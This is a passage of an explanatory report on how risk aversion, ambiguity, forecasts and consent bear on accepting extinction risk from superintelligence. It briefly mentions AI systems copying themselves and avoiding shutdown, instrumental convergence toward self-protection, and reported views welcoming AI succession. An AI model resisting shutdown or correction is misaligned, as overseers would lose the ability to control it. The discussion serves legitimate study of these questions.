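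The surgery comparison has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the numbers. A surgeon needs the patient's consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before going ahead. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. On the forum he said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the choice whoever makes it. This is true, but in practice a few companies and governments may decide for everyone, including people who would refuse the operation whatever the odds. A worldwide vote against going ahead would also bind people who disagreed with it, including old and seriously ill people, who have the most to gain in Bostrom's models.

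## Does aversion to risk always favour caution?

Aversion to risk favours caution when the cautious option is the less risky one. The growth models assumed that doing without superintelligence carried no danger, so more sharply curved utility lowered the cut-off for acceptable risk. The result can reverse if waiting is dangerous too, or if some futures are worse than extinction. The answer also depends on whether a person is averse to bad outcomes or to unknown odds.

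### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Risk-weighted expected utility is a theory for people like the coffee drinker who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but won't gamble for it. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, illustrates it with a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%), so its expected utility is 4.

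Another way to reach 4 is to start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvements. The trip is certain to be worth at least 2. There is an 80% chance of at least 1 more, and a 40% chance of a further 3:

2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4

Buchak's theory lets people replace each of these probabilities, p, with a function r(p) that describes their attitude to risk. Certainty always keeps its full weight. If r(p) is p², the 80% counts as 64% and the 40% as 16%:

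2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12

Less likely improvements lose a larger share of their weight. Someone with this function would prefer a sure 3.5 to going to the beach.

The same function changes the verdict on the thousand imagined futures. The second forecaster expected four catastrophes at −500, 906 modest gains at +1 and 90 large gains at +20, for a mean of +0.7. With p², the total is

−500 + 0.996² × 501 + 0.09² × 19 = −2.8

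so this person should refuse to build superintelligence, even though they accept all the forecaster's probabilities and scores.

Curved utility could also explain a single refusal like this one, but not every pattern of choices. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) gives an example. Someone prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same person prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice makes sense only if the large benefit is worth less than twice the small one, and the second only if it is worth more than twice, so no utility function can explain both. With p², both choices are reasonable whenever the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times the small one.

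These preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing in a third gamble, because the two choices differ only in a 98% chance of the small benefit, which both options in the first choice include. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have each argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak replies to them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020).

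### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak's theory helps show when risk aversion favours action. Suppose the world faces a small chance of a terrible event, scored −100, and a small chance of a wonderful one, scored +100. If neither happens, the score is 0. Buchak compares three programmes that each raise the expected score by 1. The table assumes that each event starts with a 5% probability and that r(p) = p².

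| Programme | What it does | Gain in expected utility | Gain in risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Cuts the chance of the terrible event to 4% | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady improvement | Adds about 1.1 if neither event happens | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket | Raises the chance of the wonderful event to 6% | 1 | 0.11 |

Buchak counts campaigns against nuclear weapons and for pandemic precautions as insurance, and settling Mars and extending lives indefinitely as lottery tickets. Research on making AI safe is insurance, but superintelligence itself could be either. If people want it for abundance or very long lives, it is a lottery ticket, and a risk-averse person should value it at much less than its expected value. If it would protect humanity from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and remove more danger than it adds, it is insurance, and the same person should want it more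 than an expected-utility maximiser does.

Extreme risk aversion can even count against insurance. Someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome gains nothing from the first programme, because the terrible event can still happen and would still score −100. As Buchak points out, they would prefer a programme that added 1 point to every future, including the terrible one. That is like making everyone slightly healthier while leaving the danger of nuclear war unchanged.

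### When survival is the gamble

So far, this report has treated extinction as the outcome to insure against. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a risk-averse person may have to view extinction differently. The argument is aimed at longtermists, who think improving the far future should be the world's top priority, and it combines their way of valuing the future with Buchak's theory.

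The model has four possible futures, which Pettigrew scores in years of extremely happy human life. In the best, 10 billion people live happily at any one time for a billion years. In the worst, the same number live in misery for just as long, perhaps because an oligarchy has enslaved them. The last two columns follow from Pettigrew's figures, with r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Score | Probability | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution to risk-weighted utility |
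|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +100 trillion | +0.3 trillion |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |
| Total | | | +99 trillion | −1.1 trillion |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so expected utility strongly favours survival. But the happy future is an unlikely improvement, and the exponent of 1.5 reduces its weight by a factor of more than 300. The weight of the miserable future rises by half, so the total falls below the score for extinction. A charity that made extinction slightly less likely would make each of the other futures slightly more likely, which this risk-averse person would consider worse.

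The person in the example is only moderately cautious. They would be roughly indifferent between seeing 35 new species of bird for certain and an even chance of seeing 100 or none. But the conclusion depends on the numbers. If the exponent is below about 1.4, survival is worth promoting again. It is also worth promoting at any plausible level of risk aversion if the probability of the miserable future is one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart.

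Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse themselves. In Pettigrew's example, eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain, and the leader must decide whether to go on but cannot consult the others. Five would continue and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone whose choice could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak had already proposed that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. According to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Buchak thinks this default matters especially for decisions that mainly affect future people. If many of those people will be risk-averse, the unwelcome conclusion might apply to everyone.

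Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion, and expects many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermists' values or with judging actions only by their consequences. The argument is most useful as a test of its premises. Someone who rejects the conclusion could deny that a miserable future is as bad as the best future is good, or could reject Buchak's theory, as Pettigrew once did.

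Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should matter in this way. They argue that if people feel the hikers' leader should turn back, a more natural explanation is that they object to exposing others to serious harm without consent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that this explains the intuition better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that there is a duty to avoid exposing others to harm without consent. Their explanation also fits cases that the principle handles badly. Most people would probably let a surgeon perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

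They also doubt that a person's attitude to risk reflects the person's interests. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the preferences about small and large benefits described earlier. One policy gives Ann the small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of the large one. Another gives Ann the gamble she likes less than the sure benefit, and Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit. Both prefer the first policy. Yet Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that the chance events can be linked so that the two policies are equally likely to produce each pattern of benefits and differ only in who gets what. An impartial government would then have no reason to pay extra for the first.

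Future people raise a further difficulty, because today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have a risky life and hate risk, while the later child would have a safe life and love risk. If she must follow the attitude of whichever child she has, either choice will be wrong, because each child's attitude favours the other choice.

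Their most practical reply is that there are better ways to prevent a miserable future than ending humanity. If an action makes misery less likely, it is better for that probability to go to happy or middling futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. People who fear permanent tyranny should therefore work against tyranny. Attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve war or terrible weapons, which could make long-term misery more likely. This reply defeats the recommendation to hasten extinction but not the valuation behind it, since a painless end would still score higher than survival in Pettigrew's model.

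The model does not support reckless AI development either. If superintelligence made both the happy and the miserable future ten times as likely, and the middling ones less likely, expected utility would rise about tenfold, but the risk-weighted total would fall from −1.1 trillion to −4.9 trillion.

### Hurrying through a dangerous period

If the world is already in danger, a cautious person may also have reason to want faster growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with "state risk", the danger from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, as opposed to inventing it. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe before reaching safety. The total risk is 18% if the stage lasts 100 years, but 9.5% if faster progress shortens it to 50 years.

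In general, the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrite the sum in terms of the level of technology, A:

X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA

where δ(A) is the yearly risk at each level and s(A) is the speed at which technology passes through it. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk there. If the danger never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping permanently at a dangerous level is the worst policy in this model, because the risk then continues for ever.

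The argument needs a reason to expect the world to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that rich societies will spend more on safety. At first, people gain a lot from extra consumption and accept new dangers to get it. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share of consumption for protection, and the yearly risk rises and then falls. For it to fall fast enough, γ must be above 1, and safety measures must be effective enough that a society which held consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. A higher γ makes general economic growth safer here, whereas in Jones's models it meant that people should accept less danger from AI.

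The effect may be small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, γ is 1.5, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

The result is harder to apply to superintelligence because much of the danger from AI may come from building new systems, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "transition risk". If the yearly risk rises in proportion to the speed of development, faster progress doesn't change the total risk, because the higher yearly risk lasts for a shorter time. They say Jones's models work this way. If the yearly risk rises with the square of the speed, perhaps because developers have less time for testing, doubling the speed doubles the total. Under either assumption, never building the dangerous system avoids this risk altogether.

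The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration makes an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain. An AI race that outpaces safety research looks more like this counterexample than their main model. They add that their result is not an argument against regulation, because growth reduces risk in the model largely by bringing forward strict safety rules.

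### Unknown probabilities

Buchak's theory and the growth models both start from definite probabilities. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When choosing between bets on the urn, most people made a pair of choices that no single estimate of the mixture could justify.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, maxmin expected utility, that fits those choices. The person considers every set of probabilities they regard as possible, works out each option's expected utility under all of them, and values the option at the lowest result. They then choose the option with the highest value:

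value of an option = the minimum of its expected utility over all the probabilities considered

A $100 bet on red is worth $33 whatever the mixture, whereas a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on "red or yellow" could be worth only $33, but "black or yellow" is always worth $67. So the person chooses red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, as most people do.

Suppose someone applies the rule to building superintelligence, where success scores +20, extinction scores −500 and waiting scores 0. The probability of extinction could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, so the expected value of building ranges from +19.5 down to −84. Someone who could settle on one probability should build if it was below 3.8%. Maxmin uses the lowest expected value, −84, which is worse than the 0 for waiting, so someone following it should wait.

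The low end of the range doesn't affect this result, which would be the same if the range ran from 19% to 20%. Much therefore depends on who sets the upper limit. A single alarming forecast can determine the decision if the decision-maker takes it seriously enough to include it in the range.

A common compromise, α-maximin, takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected utilities. In this example, the person should build only if they give the best case a weight of at least 81%.

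The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, is a less extreme alternative that uses the whole range of probabilities and lets people consider some more plausible than others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The expected score for building is then +9.1, so a person who doesn't mind ambiguity should build. The smooth model applies a curved function to the expected scores of +19.5 and −84 before averaging them, which gives the bad case more influence. If we add 100 to every score, to keep them all positive, and use the square root as the function, building averages 10.24 and waiting scores 10, so the person should still build. With the logarithm, which bends more sharply, the figures are 4.58 and 4.61, so the person should wait. As the curve gets sharper still, the results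 approach those of maxmin.

All these calculations treat waiting as safe. Suppose instead that the probability of extinction from nuclear war, pandemics and other threats while people wait could be anything up to 25%. The table shows the worst case for each option, depending on how much of this background risk superintelligence would remove if it didn't cause extinction itself.

| Background risk | Worst case for building | Worst case for waiting | Maxmin choice |
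|---|---|---|---|
| None | −84 | 0 | Wait |
| Up to 25%, and superintelligence removes all of it | −84 | −125 | Build |
| Up to 25%, and superintelligence halves it | −136 | −125 | Wait |
| Up to 25%, and superintelligence has no effect on it | −188 | −125 | Wait |

Maxmin can therefore favour building, but only if superintelligence would remove most of a background risk that might be very large. In this example, building is better if it would cut the 25% to less than about 10%. People who expect AI to protect humanity would need evidence that its effect would be that large and that the other threats are serious.

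Aversion to ambiguity can also conflict with aversion to risk. Suppose it is unclear whether Buchak's insurance programme would reduce the chance of the terrible event by 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points. Under maxmin, the programme is worth 0.5, half as much as the steady improvement. A person who dislikes ambiguity might therefore prefer malaria nets to AI safety research, even though a person who dislikes risk prefers the research.

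That comparison assumes people know how large the danger is and are unsure only about the remedy. If the size of the danger is unknown, the remedy can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose a company will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, with a risk between 0.1% and 20%, and research would halve the risk. The research raises the expected score by about 0.3 points if the true risk is 0.1%, and from −84 to −32 if it is 20%. Under maxmin, this research is very valuable because most of its benefit comes in the worst case.

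Governments must also combine the views of experts who disagree. In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) gives the example of a policymaker who must regulate AI when some experts foresee great benefits and others extinction. He proves that, under certain conditions, a planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare but fears that all the experts' models are wrong will always adopt one expert's belief and disregard the rest, rather than take the obvious approach of averaging their probabilities.

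This is because such a planner distrusts mixtures. If one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, the average of about 10% may correspond to no theory that anyone holds. The result does not require the planner to choose the most pessimistic expert. The planner can still average under stricter conditions, which include some overlap between the experts' beliefs. Mudekereza uses AI only as an opening example and applies the result to medical treatment, asset prices and macroeconomics, so the paper does not estimate how much AI risk to accept. Surveys usually combine forecasts by averaging them, but the paper shows that wanting a robust policy may be a reason not to.

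### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a less mathematical response to unknown probabilities. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version of the precautionary principle is modest, and few people on either side of the AI debate would reject it. Stronger versions would ban an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

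The strong versions resemble maximin, an older and cruder rule than Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. In the example without background risk, the worst outcome of building scores −500 and waiting scores 0, so maximin favours waiting even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion and success would be worth a million points. Maxmin expected utility takes probabilities into account, so with a risk of up to 20%, it favours building once success is worth more than 125 points.

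The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a bad rule for most regulation because it can require people to give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. He finds it more attractive when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and removing the danger would not cost a great deal or forfeit very large gains.

Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about catastrophe. Whether it meets the condition about probabilities depends on how much one trusts the forecasts, which disagree widely but still provide some information. The condition that following maximin must sacrifice little is the hardest to satisfy. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring only somewhat higher incomes would give up little by following maximin, but someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for longer lives would give up a lot. Sunstein recognises that new technologies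 may have a small or unknown chance of extraordinarily good results, and that a rule which considers only the worst cases leaves these out.

Strong precaution is also hard to apply when every option is dangerous. A rule against any activity that might cause a catastrophe would forbid building superintelligence, but would also forbid waiting if superintelligence might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If both options could end in extinction, they have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

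## Why do people facing the same odds reach opposite conclusions?

People who agree about the chance of extinction can still disagree about building superintelligence because some tolerate more risk than others. But this difference matters only if the chance lies within a certain range. For example, three people with a γ of 1, 2 and 3 would accept the tenfold-consumption gamble at extinction risks of up to 28%, 13% and 8% respectively. They would all accept if all three think the risk is 5% and all refuse if they think it is 40%, so γ affects the answer only between 8% and 28%.

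In Jones's model of permanently faster growth, the range is 1.9% to 35%. The table shows who would go ahead at five published estimates of the risk. The estimates are only roughly comparable, because some cover extinction alone and others include permanent disempowerment.

| Estimated risk | Whose estimate | Who accepts the tenfold gamble | Who accepts the risk for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | All three | All three |
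| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 | All three | γ = 1 and γ = 2 |
| 5% | Median AI researcher, 2023 | All three | γ = 1 |
| 25% | Median participant due at the 2026 existential security summit | γ = 1 | γ = 1 |
| 50% | Geoffrey Irving | Nobody | Nobody |

A cautious person with a γ of 3 who trusts the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% accepts both gambles, and so does a bold person with a γ of 1 who fears a 25% risk. They would vote the same way despite disagreeing about how large the risk is and how much risk to accept. Beliefs also vary more than attitudes do here. The higher risk estimate is 66 times the lower one, while the highest cut-off in the growth model is 18 times the lowest.

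The range depends on what people expect from AI. If AI also halved mortality, Jones's range would rise to between 26.5% and 57%, and all three people would accept a 25% risk. Growiec and Prettner's cut-offs run from 0.001% to 45%, so attitude to risk could matter at every estimate in the table except Irving's, though mostly because a year of life has such a high value in their model.

### Eight weeks of argument

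If the disagreement comes mostly from different beliefs, discussion might narrow it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week attempt in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had recommended the worried group. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

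The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument may not have caused even that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

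The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. AI's economic effects in the next few years, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux for either group.

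The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of severe harms from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, which gives the sceptics far less reason to stop a project today.

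Some of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Both groups said they would change their estimates considerably if people they respected changed theirs, which suggests that opinions on AI risk partly depend on whom a person trusts.

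The project measured participants' probabilities but not how much risk they would tolerate, though some sceptics commented on this. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance. Anyone who would refuse faster growth at a 1% risk is stricter than Jones's planner with a γ of 3. So a sceptic and a worried specialist could support the same precautions without agreeing on the odds. The project can't show how common such views are, because it had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose for their disagreement.

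### What AI researchers believe

Field (2025) suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that unfamiliarity with the arguments is part of the reason experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

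| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon mostly thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it mostly disagreed (1.8). The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources.

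Field concludes that efforts to communicate AI safety should begin with its basic concepts. This may help, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to learn them. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Rosenberg and colleagues' study is a more direct test. Its sceptics spent far longer on the arguments than most machine-learning researchers ever will, but hardly changed their minds.

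The wording of a question can also make researchers look more or less alarmed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. Yet when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, existential risk was not the main answer (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). A person can hold both views, because someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance may still worry more about a harm that seems nearly certain.

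### Measuring tolerance for risk

Few of these studies measured attitude to risk separately from belief. Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and colleagues did so in a November 2023 survey, which asked nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. On a ten-point scale, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, NDTV reports. The researchers also asked whether people would take a gamble in a lottery. Men and women who would take it saw AI as about equally risky, and a clear gap appeared only among those who would not, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*.

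The researchers also varied how certain AI's economic effects were. Women were more sceptical than men only when the effects were uncertain (Northeastern University, 2026). If women just disliked the technology more, the difference should have remained when the effects were certain. This is reasonable evidence that attitude to risk affects opinions about AI, but the overall difference between women and men was only half a point, and the experiment was about jobs and the economy. Like the income survey, a lottery over money can't show how highly people value survival.

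Other studies are less informative about tolerance, and reveal little about how large a chance of extinction a given temperament leads people to accept. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) combined people's concerns about mental health, climate, privacy and jobs into an index of perceived risk, which accounted for 9–20% of the predictive weight in statistical models of how often people use generative AI. This shows that people who see more danger behave differently, which could be true even if everyone tolerated danger equally. *From Locus of Control to Fear* examined fear of AI and discomfort with uncertainty among young adults in several Arab countries, but used a convenience sample that was 74% female and questioned people only once.

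### Age, income and who gains

Two people with the same beliefs and attitudes can still reach opposite conclusions if one expects to live much longer than the other. With discounting, the highest risk Bostrom found worth accepting was 87% for someone with five years left to live and 34% for someone with 60. If both put the risk at 50%, the first should want the launch and the second should oppose it. Serious illness raises the acceptable risk in the same way as old age.

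Income matters too, even among people with the same γ, because those who already consume more have less left to gain. With Jones's γ = 2 curve, the cut-off for the tenfold gamble is 13% for someone with the average American's consumption. The same formula gives 26% for someone who consumes half as much and 1.3% for someone who consumes ten times as much.

On this reasoning, the people who run AI companies should be especially cautious, since another fortune would add almost nothing to their lives. If they accept a substantial risk anyway, the desire to consume more does not explain it well. Their utility may keep rising as they get richer, or they may want fame, longer lives or a place in history.

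The gains may also go to only some of the people who bear the risk. If one person in ten gets 91 times their present consumption and the rest get nothing extra, someone who knows they will win should accept a risk of up to 14% at γ = 2, while the other nine should accept none. Given their own interests, the future winners would be right to call a 5% risk prudent, and everyone else would be right to call it reckless.

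### Why people who fear extinction still build

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Shortly afterwards, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave his estimate of over 10%. Franzen (2026) recounts both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Hubinger's estimate shows that someone can work at an AI company without thinking the danger is negligible.

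People may choose to build superintelligence without an unusual appetite for risk, because somebody else may build it if they don't. The blogger Goedecke explains that if a superintelligence is coming anyway, and the first one will quickly leave all others behind, a person might feel obliged to try to build it first. Suppose a company thinks its own system would carry a 10% risk and a rival's 20%. The 10% risk is above the cut-off for faster growth at both γ = 2 and γ = 3, so building isn't worth it if nobody else would build. But if the rival would otherwise build first, the company halves the risk by getting there before it. If the company's entry makes everyone hurry, however, and the winner's system then carries a 25% risk whoever wins, joining the race is worse than leaving it to the rival.

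People who take the danger seriously disagree about how others will react. Scott Alexander opposes the view that worried employees should resign and warn the public. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up. The reply is a little unfair because the plan includes safety research, but any company can believe that it is the careful one, and most of them must be wrong.

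In a race, the decision also falls to whichever company is most willing to take the gamble. Suppose ten companies could build the system, and each has an independent 20% chance of deciding that the gamble is worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The company that does will tend to have an unusually low estimate of the risk or an unusually high cut-off, even if AI founders as a group are no bolder than anyone else. This differs from the choice Growiec and Prettner study, which a benevolent planner makes on behalf of humanity.

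The problem is worse if Jones is right that some entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk, and if this is true of AI companies. But Jones's claim is an economist's impression and isn't based on measurement.

### Would happy AIs make up for extinction?

The chance of extinction that people find acceptable also depends on how much they value survival, as Smith (2026) observes in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*. Utilitarians judge an outcome by its total wellbeing, no matter who has it, so those who think AIs can be happy may mind human extinction less.

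In the tenfold gamble at γ = 2, the gain is 0.9 and the loss from extinction is 6, which puts the cut-off at 13%. If the AIs that replaced humanity would have lives worth 90% of what was lost, the net loss falls to 0.6 and the cut-off rises to 60%. If there is only a one in nine chance that they would have such lives, their lives would be worth 10% of the loss in expectation, and the cut-off rises only to 14%.

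The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Some people in the field hold similar views. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession". Torres (2026), another critic of the companies, describes in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* an employee of Elon Musk's xAI who wrote that people should accept their fate if a worthy successor killed them for their atoms. Musk fired him. These cases don't show that such views guide decisions at the companies or that the people who hold them reached them through utilitarianism.

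Effective altruists, many of whom are sympathetic to utilitarianism, discussed the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One said that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want people to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another said that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals instead of anyone's wellbeing, including its own, so even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve the safety problem first. A third wasn't sure, since an AI might happen to value its own wellbeing.

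The replies weaken the charge against utilitarians who doubt that an AI that killed everyone would live well afterwards. They have less force when someone is confident that it would, and Hendrycks's warning is correct about that person. Field's survey gives a little evidence of how the two attitudes are related. The safety researchers were the group most inclined to think that AI welfare may matter, but they mostly wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon". Ten or so people are too few to settle the question, and few of them may have worked at the companies Hendrycks has in mind.

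Hendrycks's *Eigenism* (2026) proposes a different theory, in which a person weights everyone's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to that person, then adds up the results. Under this theory, someone who feels little connection to AIs would never trade humanity for them. One of the forum's readers complained that, by the paper's figures, a family dog counts for about three-quarters as much as all strangers from different cultures combined. Another objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, as slave owners might once have done.

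### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who comes to a rising drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström objects that AI companies, unlike the driver, make a comparable decision for eight billion people without asking them.

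Asking everybody about every risk is impossible. Drivers impose a tiny danger on strangers, and nobody thinks they need the strangers' permission. There must be some probability of extinction so low that a company may ignore it, and the dispute is about how low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, because he hopes that AI would save humanity from other dangers. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström gives no figure for his own parameter, but thinks the present risk is well above 10% and far too high.

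He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If each new model carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. A limit has to cover all development, including competitors' releases, and no single company controls that.

Informed consent, as used in medicine, is hard to extend to a decision like this. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that informed consent includes the right to opt out. Giving everyone that right would amount to a ban, and without it the decision procedure may be fair but isn't informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Writing in August 2025, he saw no sign of either condition being met.

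Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field of existential risk studies has mostly defined existential risk by the values of a small group, who are utilitarian, hope to transform humanity through technology and give great weight to the far future. Most people don't share those values. If that is right, replacing company executives with a committee of experts on existential risk would not make the decision representative.

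Who decides can change the cut-off as much as any of the models do. Under Pettigrew's rule for the hikers' leader, which gives extra weight to the more cautious members of the group, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would be about 1.9%, near the bottom of Jones's range. A majority vote could lower it to 1.1% or less if voters were as cautious as most people in the income survey, though voters who hoped for much longer lives would accept more risk. Even if a majority settled on 1.1%, voters who believed the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% would approve the project, while those who believed the median AI expert's 3% would reject it.

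## How much should be spent or delayed to reduce the risk?

Most governments will decide how much to spend on safety research, how quickly companies may expand their systems, and which systems to forbid, rather than hold a single vote on whether to build superintelligence. These decisions, like the decision to build, depend on the probability of catastrophe and the value of survival. They also depend on how much a given amount of money or delay would reduce the danger, about which there is very little evidence.

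### What is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

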